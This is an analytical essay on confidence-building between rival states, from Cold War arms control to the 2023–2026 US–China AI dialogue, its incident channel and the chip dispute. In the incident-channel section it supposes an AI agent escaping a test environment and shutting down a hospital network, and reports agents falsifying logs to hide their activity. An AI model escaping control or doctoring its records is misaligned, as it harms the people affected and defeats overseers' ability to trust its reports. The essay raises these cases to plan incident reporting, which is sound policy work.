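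On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. The consultation agreement had no procedure for emergencies, and American diplomats struggled for hours to get Chinese officials to answer their calls. When delegates met under the agreement that September, they disagreed over whether the flight had been legal. By then the Pentagon had restricted its own contacts with the Chinese military, so both governments were treating the talks as dispensable.

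In November 2014, the United States and China built on their first agreement, by then 16 years old, by adopting voluntary rules for encounters between ships. They added rules for aircraft the next year. Behaviour improved only briefly. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

The maritime meetings were among the military talks that China cancelled in August 2022 over the speaker's visit to Taiwan. As Kimmel notes, China also suspended law-enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change, which many people had recommended as a subject because it seemed safe from military quarrels. Six months later, after a US fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on a telephone link that the two ministries had set up in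 2008 for such a crisis. The Chinese military did not connect the call, and the defence ministry in Beijing later said that the shooting had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit to restore military contacts.

These steps failed for reasons beyond their small size. The 1972 agreement was also small, and the American and Soviet navies maintained it through worse crises than the visit to Taiwan. But those navies operated close to each other all over the world, and each wanted protection from the other's harassment. China's main complaint is that American ships and aircraft operate near its coast at all. Rules that make those operations safer also make them easier to continue, and according to American officials, their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to giving a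 speeding driver a seat belt. For Beijing, the risk of an accident is one of the few things that might keep the Americans away. Beijing therefore saw maritime safety, which Washington considered a tractable technical subject, as a concession on sovereignty.

### Did the small steps cause the large ones?

Large agreements can follow small ones without any help from them. Suppose that relations between two states are warm in 30 per cent of years and cold in the rest. In a warm year they reach a small agreement with probability 0.8 and a large one with probability 0.5. In a cold year the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05. Within each kind of year, the small agreement has no effect on the large one. The chance of a large agreement in a year with a small one is then

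(0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.127/0.38,

or about 33 per cent. In a year without a small agreement the chance is about 9 per cent. A historian who looked only at the agreements would find large ones more than three times as likely alongside small ones, and might conclude that small steps work.

During the Cold War, small and large agreements came in clusters, after the Cuban missile crisis, at the 1972 summit and under Gorbachev. Between the clusters, existing small agreements did not keep relations from deteriorating. Large agreements have sometimes come before small ones. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington naval conference by offering to scrap 30 of his own country's capital ships, and the powers signed a treaty within three months. Bush's nuclear cuts of September 1991 were equally abrupt, but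 they followed years of smaller agreements with the Soviet Union.

People who recommend small steps tend to cite cases that led to larger agreements. The hotline and the Helsinki notices are famous partly because treaties followed them. China's border agreements allow a comparison that doesn't select cases by their outcome. In 1996 China agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to exchange information on forces near their common borders. A year later the five agreed to limit those forces, and in 2004 China and Russia settled the last of their border. China and India also agreed on border measures in 1993 and 1996, but they never settled the border, and in June 2020 at least 24 soldiers from the two countries died in a fight in the Galwan valley. The soldiers used clubs and stones, probably because the 1996 agreement barred them from opening fire near the de facto border. China took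 similar first steps in both cases, and the results depended largely on whether both countries wanted a settlement.

A broader survey avoids some of this bias. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, examine attempts to limit weapons from ancient prohibitions to recent treaties, including failures. They attribute the outcomes to how much states want a limit and how feasible it is. States want a limit less when the weapon has high military value and more when they consider it horrible. A limit is more feasible if the rule is clear, armed forces can comply, others can verify compliance, and few states have to agree.

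These conditions do not include the order in which states reach agreements. The closest factor, which Scharre and Lamberth take from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, is that an existing treaty on a weapon may help later ones, unless new technology makes the weapon more useful. Scharre and Lamberth also recommend dialogue and early efforts to shape the technology, writing that "small steps today could help lay the groundwork for future successes", but they do not compare countries that took such steps with countries that did not. Their definition of success also requires states to restrain their weapons in some way, so a hotline could not count as a success however often leaders used it.

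The survey nevertheless gives a reason to expect less from starting with easy issues. In the later journal version, Lamberth and Scharre observe that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which they list among the Cold War's multilateral agreements, kept nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, where neither superpower much wanted to put them. Issues are often easy to agree on because governments have little to lose. A government that behaves well on such an issue may, like the untrustworthy partner in the trial, behave differently when the stakes are larger.

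These cases give modest support to the sequencing claim. The Stockholm rules built on Helsinki's, and the 1988 experiment removed an obstacle to a treaty that both governments had already signed. In both cases, officials used the results of the small step when negotiating the large one. There is much less evidence that small agreements made hostile leaders trust each other.

### Small agreements in place of large ones

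A small agreement can also make a larger one less likely. The partial test ban of 1963 is the best example, although Kennedy called it a first step. Fallout had made nuclear testing visible and frightening, and the treaty removed most of the fallout. Kimball and Boese conclude that this reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Kennedy had also won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not complete a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

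Kennedy's alternative to a partial test ban in July 1963 was probably no treaty and more fallout, rather than a full ban. On the first day of the Moscow talks, Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, and the US Senate would hardly have approved a full ban without any. The partial ban did weaken the later campaign for a full one, which could no longer point to strontium in children's milk, but a government could accept that loss and still have been right to sign.

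Stating the larger goal in the small agreement did not prevent this. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties said they sought to end all nuclear tests for all time and were determined to continue negotiating. The promise had no deadline, and none of them faced consequences for leaving it unfulfilled.

Kimmel reports a related charge from American critics of talks with China, that Beijing gains from drawn-out negotiations because nothing changes while they last. He adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, so that they can announce something at a summit, look responsible, or delay binding rules. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking gave both leaders an announcement and had little lasting effect. But the charge holds only if a stronger measure was available and the talks delayed it. In the maritime case, nobody has shown that China would have accepted binding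 rules in 1998 if the Americans had turned down annual meetings.

The form of a small agreement affects how easily a government can use it for delay. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, argues that informal measures bring quick results and may rebuild trust in arms control, but that states can easily reverse or ignore them. Péczeli also discusses a limited treaty, proposed by the former American nuclear official Linton Brooks, which, like the 1988 experiment, addresses the issue blocking a larger negotiation. Russia has demanded limits on missile defences before it will discuss further nuclear cuts, and the United States is unlikely to accept them. Under Brooks's treaty, each side would declare how many interceptors it planned to deploy over, say, the next ten years, and where. It would update the declaration annually and give about three years' notice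 of changes. Russia would not get its limits, but it would have less reason to prepare for a sudden American build-up.

An expiry date is another safeguard. SALT I's freeze on missile launchers lasted only five years, so both governments knew in 1972 that they would have to negotiate again or lose it. They missed the deadline but kept observing the freeze while they talked, and signed SALT II in June 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later, and the Senate never voted on the treaty.

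## The official US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials began their talks on AI with a broad agenda and made almost no progress. Since then, the two governments have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons and a channel for reporting accidents. According to Washington, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Throughout, they have disagreed about whether they can discuss safety without also discussing American limits on chip sales to China.

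### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

On 15 November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Beijing and Washington needed an emergency line for AI. The two governments did not agree to set one up until September 2026.

American and Chinese officials met once for talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls. The official statements partly support this account, but both sides reported making complaints. China's foreign ministry said its delegates had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese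 AI, and the White House said its delegates had complained about China's misuse of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The four attendees' accounts are compatible with this explanation. But a government that sees safety talks as part of a dispute over technology will send diplomats who raise that dispute, so better-matched delegations would have solved only part of the problem. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A country that is behind has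 some reason for this suspicion, since a common limit could make its rival's lead permanent.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. Both governments published the same commitment, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. A military could let software sort radar warnings and draft a list of responses, as long as a person made the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from Concordia AI, reports that he would like the two countries to agree on red lines and to bring Britain, France and Russia into the commitment.

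MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint conditional on the other's. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, and the negotiators decided only when and where to say so. Sullivan valued the statement as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". It was also easy to agree to because, as far as outsiders can tell, neither military had to change its plans.

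### Two years without talks, and Claude Mythos

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but found it much more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. The two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. Interest revived after 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Officials in both capitals could imagine such a model breaking into banks, hospitals and government databases. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two sides had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

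Both countries were alarmed, but for Beijing part of the danger was that a rival had Mythos and China did not. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

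Chinese attitudes to extreme risks have also shifted since Geneva. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai now publicly discuss artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In July 2026 Xi devoted one of the four parts of a major speech to AI safety. A Chinese delegation would probably find it harder today to dismiss the subject as academic.

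### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit said the two countries should build a stable relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". On AI, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry waited until 19 May and then confirmed only that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" and that the governments would hold a dialogue.

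Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to happen. In the meantime the governments traded accusations and restrictions. Xiao lists American limits on imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, a report in a Chinese government database of a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba's internal ban on Claude, and Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Chinese commentators wrote that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway (Asia Times, 2026). By September, Bessent was calling for guardrails and closer communication between the "world's two leading AI powers", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026).

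### The September texts

On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to negotiate about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single closing sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

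Xi came to Washington that week. Afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed on, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
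| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts are otherwise so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The name was the main point they left open. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing kept writing "AI" and said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This was an easy way to let each leader use his own term, but it could cause trouble if an official took "SI incident" to mean only an incident involving a system smarter than people, because that would exclude most accidents with AI agents so far.

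The leaders described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), but much American AI policy has the declared purpose of guarding against China. Two days after the ministry published this account, a foreign ministry spokesman called the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway" but repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

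### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out the American aims more fully than before. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

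The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, contain three different commitments: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

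Suppose an admiral in one of the two navies sends fifty uncrewed ships into disputed waters, and the ships then choose their own targets. The navy has kept Bessent's last commitment, because a human launched the operation, but it has broken the promise to involve humans in any military decision. It may also have let AI act autonomously in a major military action, depending on whether each attack counts as a separate action. An agreement that covers only the order to begin would not reduce most of the danger from autonomous weapons.

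China has not confirmed any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xi had said much the same in July and September, and the report does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included the agreement in a written statement. At Lima, both had published the sentence about nuclear weapons. Xi may well have agreed with Trump when they met, but Beijing has issued no text that others could hold it to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as late as 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

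In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and later announced "joint guardrails" without describing them (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times). Both militaries are still pursuing AI. The Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on AI recommendations unless someone defines in advance which decisions people must make.

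Both governments had promised another exchange for November, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had called the dialogue's "next round". But neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of officials on AI, so the leaders' conversation may have been the only exchange.

Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at a Miami resort that Trump's family owns (WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026)). AI was one of the three main subjects on the American agenda for the summit, but under the heading of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Tariffs were more urgent for the two leaders, because their trade truce would expire on 10 January 2027.

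### What an incident channel needs

The United States and China have agreed to an incident channel, a line for warning each other of a serious AI accident or attack. Berkowitz observes that they have not said which incidents would justify using it or what a notification would contain.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment, breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu and shuts it down. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to American servers. If nobody explains, they may conclude that the United States has attacked a hospital. The channel is supposed to get a warning to Beijing before officials there act on that conclusion.

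The company has to tell its own government first. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. China already has some rules of this kind. A California law now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office that has no channel for communicating with Beijing. Even a conscientious company may report late. In the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the developer's own records were unreliable.

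Officials then need a threshold for notifying the other side. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The choice of threshold would affect both the number of alerts and the number of serious incidents missed. If agents made 200 unauthorised intrusions in a year, 4 of them serious, a broad rule that caught 90 per cent of the serious ones and 5 per cent of the others would generate about 13 alerts, only about one in four of them for a serious incident. A strict rule that caught half of the serious ones and 0.5 per cent of the others would generate about 3 alerts, two of them for serious incidents. But it would miss two serious incidents a year, either of which might look like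 an attack.

The broad rule is probably better to begin with. Thirteen messages a year is manageable, and routine messages would give the officers on each side practice with one another. The strict rule might leave the line unused for months, and nobody would know whether the line worked until a crisis.

The channel would also need people to answer it. Triolo thinks they should be dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, because the people who understand frontier systems work mostly in companies and universities, while the authority to manage a crisis lies with the government. She would start with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build something more formal later. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders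 quickly. That requires a rule for passing messages upwards, since a technician who understands the alert may have no way of reaching the president. The two militaries already have a crisis line, which China declined to answer in 2023. Technical staff at a civilian agency might feel freer to answer, but only if their superiors had given them permission in advance.

The content of an alert needs protection. Beijing would need to know which systems the agent had entered, how to recognise it and how to stop it. The alert could omit how the agent escaped, since those details could help a Chinese developer or hacker reproduce the failure. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. They could agree not to use alerts for intelligence, prosecution or publicity. Compliance would be hard to check, so the sender would still leave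 out anything too sensitive to risk sharing.

Two difficulties would remain even with good procedures. First, as in the Green-Land exercise, the recipient would need more than the sender's word that an attack was an accident. Second, Washington would probably have more accidents to report, at least at first, because American companies run more of the most advanced agents. If both governments followed the same rule faithfully, Beijing would learn more about American failures than Washington would about Chinese ones. American officials might then suspect China of hiding incidents when it had fewer to report.

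### Choosing the first topics

Researchers and former officials have tried to work out which other topics the dialogue should take up first. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) uses its comparison of American and Chinese documents to recommend topics, leaving out those too closely tied to existing disputes. It recommends that official talks cover national security matters, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors. Governments and companies would discuss technical standards for reliability and adversarial testing. Industry groups would discuss ways of recording where content came from, and Track 2 talks would explore newer approaches to safety. Comparing documents can identify topics both countries are willing to write about, but not what they would concede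 to each other.

Kimmel instead asked two groups to rate twelve topics, drawn partly from Siddiqui and colleagues' work, from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. One group was made up of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was made up of six people from Track 2 dialogues or AI safety.

| Source | Topics it favours for early talks | Basis |
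|---|---|---|
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Tests for dangerous capabilities; keeping them from non-state actors | Overlap between documents |
| Kimmel, former officials only | Nuclear risk; using new models to repair open-source software | The only two topics they rated above 50 per cent for feasibility |
| Kimmel, feasibility and value combined | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; nuclear risk | Highest combined ratings |
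| Xiao | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Her judgement |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks; help with weapons; errors that could damage infrastructure | Their judgement |

The poll is too small to rank topics that scored close together. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale. Kimmel found the former officials through his professional connections and the other group through connections and referrals, so the respondents may share his outlook. The former officials were all American, and no current official of either government took part. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll does not independently confirm their list.

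Kimmel recommends starting with chemical, biological and similar threats. The seven former negotiators rated the feasibility of that topic no higher than 50 per cent, and it ranked first because people also thought it valuable. If talks should start with what is tractable, the negotiators' ratings favour nuclear risk, on which the two countries already have the Lima sentence and formed a working group in 2024.

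Non-state misuse appears on almost every list of proposed topics for the talks, because a terrorist with a capable model could attack either country, and neither government has to admit anything about its own conduct to discuss it. But anybody can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and most leading Chinese models are open-weight. If the Americans propose keeping dangerous models away from criminals, the Chinese may see an attempt to restrict how their companies compete. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press for such restrictions, partly because Washington encourages open models at home. They would instead have the two countries work together on making open models safer, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

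Xiao thinks that protecting children and helping workers whose jobs change may be the least sensitive subjects. Cooperating on them would be an easy way to show goodwill, but success would be little evidence of whether either government would warn the other about an escaped AI agent.

### The quarrel over chips

China's main complaint since Geneva has been American export controls on advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent remotely in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In September, Xiao had asked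 both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue.

The Chinese argument is that Washington cannot sincerely ask for cooperation on AI while trying to stop China from building it. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes this argument more carefully in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States defined alone. She also fears that "AI security" could become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, cloud services and scientific exchange.

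Americans who want both controls and talks reply that controls are meant to slow China's progress, while safety talks are meant to prevent accidents whatever the pace. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tougher controls, has said that such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. Many Americans who distrust China hold both views. MacCarthy and Schonander also separate controls from safety talks, but they add a condition that McGuire does not, which is that Washington should not use the talks to limit what Chinese models can do, because that would achieve by negotiation what the controls are meant to achieve.

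This condition is the more important half of the bargain. Keeping chips off the agenda lets the United States keep its controls without giving anything up, but Beijing gets something in return only if the talks do not become a second set of controls. Kimmel proposed leaving chips to the economic talks. That separation will be hard to maintain because Bessent and He Lifeng began the new dialogue inside the trade negotiations, so the same people now handle safety in the same talks.

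Still, China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the November rules, and Xi called there for more coordination on AI. In 2022, by contrast, China broke off several dialogues over a visit to Taiwan. The comparison is only mildly encouraging, because Xi was hosting the summit and wanted tariff cuts, which gave him reasons unrelated to AI to avoid a confrontation.

### The American fear of conceding too much

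Many American officials worry that China will gain from the talks and give nothing. Aalok Mehta, of the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the race would have a single winner. Trump has also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has little reason to accept an agreement that slows it down.

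A more specific worry is that China could say it is behind in AI and ask for easier terms. It pleaded weakness in the negotiations over its entry to the World Trade Organization, and again over hacking under Obama, and obtained terms that many in Washington came to think had disadvantaged American companies. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the Geneva talks, doubts China's professed lack of interest in artificial general intelligence. He thinks Chinese companies are behind because they lack computing power, and that their leaders know it.

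The record so far does not support the fear, reported by Kimmel, that China will prolong the talks to prevent change. The United States tightened its chip rules, restricted foreign access to Mythos and considered sanctions while the dialogue was being arranged or was under way. The talks have not delayed anything Washington wanted to do to China, but they may have helped both governments put off doing anything about their own developers. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and a reluctant government can cite a dialogue as evidence that it is acting.

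### The case for a modest technical exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should avoid bargaining altogether. Specialists from the main government agencies would meet often and tell each other how they assess a short list of risks, how they test models and what they do about failures. Neither side's actions would depend on the other's promises. MacCarthy and Schonander take this idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and cite Lima as their precedent. Limits on releasing models might come up later, after the exchanges had built some trust.

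They contrasted this with more ambitious plans. McGuire wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Triolo wanted a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines on cyberattacks, biosecurity and model theft. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought even Triolo's plan was too ambitious for the next phase. They were somewhat too pessimistic, since by the end of September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, though without any red lines.

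Their proposal has advantages. It involves no concessions to haggle over, and it needs no verification because neither side promises anything that needs checking. It would also survive a change of leaders better than a bargain between two presidents. If the two countries are in an assurance game, in which each is willing to be careful as long as the other is, learning that Chinese laboratories run serious tests might be enough to stop American laboratories from cutting theirs.

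The exchange would do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a government gains by skipping tests whatever its rival does and so will skip them whatever it hears. The exchange is also riskier than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. Their agenda includes red teaming, alignment and ways of controlling models, and RAND regards some of this work as useful for building more capable systems. The participants also need some reciprocity. If American engineers kept describing their methods and heard only general principles in return, they would soon have nothing more to say. Sam Bresnick of CSET proposes a smaller start, telling VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

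### The talks against the 2019 advice

The talks have produced little reciprocity so far, though both governments use the word constantly. The White House speaks of "fairness and reciprocity", and Xi of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", presumably adding "respect" as a complaint about American restrictions. The two governments have exchanged announcements, but neither has yet given the other anything it would rather have kept, such as a report on an accident that was not already public. Neither has therefore had the chance to refuse to reciprocate. The clearest like-for-like exchanges have been the hostile ones that Xiao lists.

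Openness about aims has improved, mostly on the American side, but this condition is half met at best. Bessent has said what Washington wants, although his emphasis moved from non-state actors in May to runaway agents in September and to testing and human judgement in November. Xiao, who works at a leading Chinese university, wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives, and that this left the Americans to shape the discussion. Official Chinese statements since then have repeated general principles. The two accounts of Shenzhen differ on whether the leaders discussed weapons.

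The record provides almost no evidence that moving stalled bilateral talks to a larger forum helps. When the Geneva talks stalled, the governments waited until the two leaders revived the talks in private meetings, rather than taking the dispute to another forum. Larger gatherings only gave the leaders a time and place to meet, as APEC summits did for Woodside, Lima and Shenzhen. In July, sources told the South China Morning Post that Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the Miami summit as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi (Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

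The advice on sequencing has held up best, with a large qualification. The Geneva talks had a broad agenda and failed, but six months later the two countries agreed on a single sentence about nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the leaders have since extended that sentence to major military operations in general, which is how the advice says small steps should grow. But different American presidents made the two agreements, and there is no sign that the American negotiators of 2026 built on the 2024 text. Even friendly observers place AI among the hard subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, suggested that the two countries build trust by starting with "something relatively easy", by which he meant farm trade (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

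The leaders have also been moving faster than their officials. On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, and nobody had announced a threshold, a contact point or a test message. Nine days later, by his account, Trump and Xi discussed the much harder question of who decides in war.
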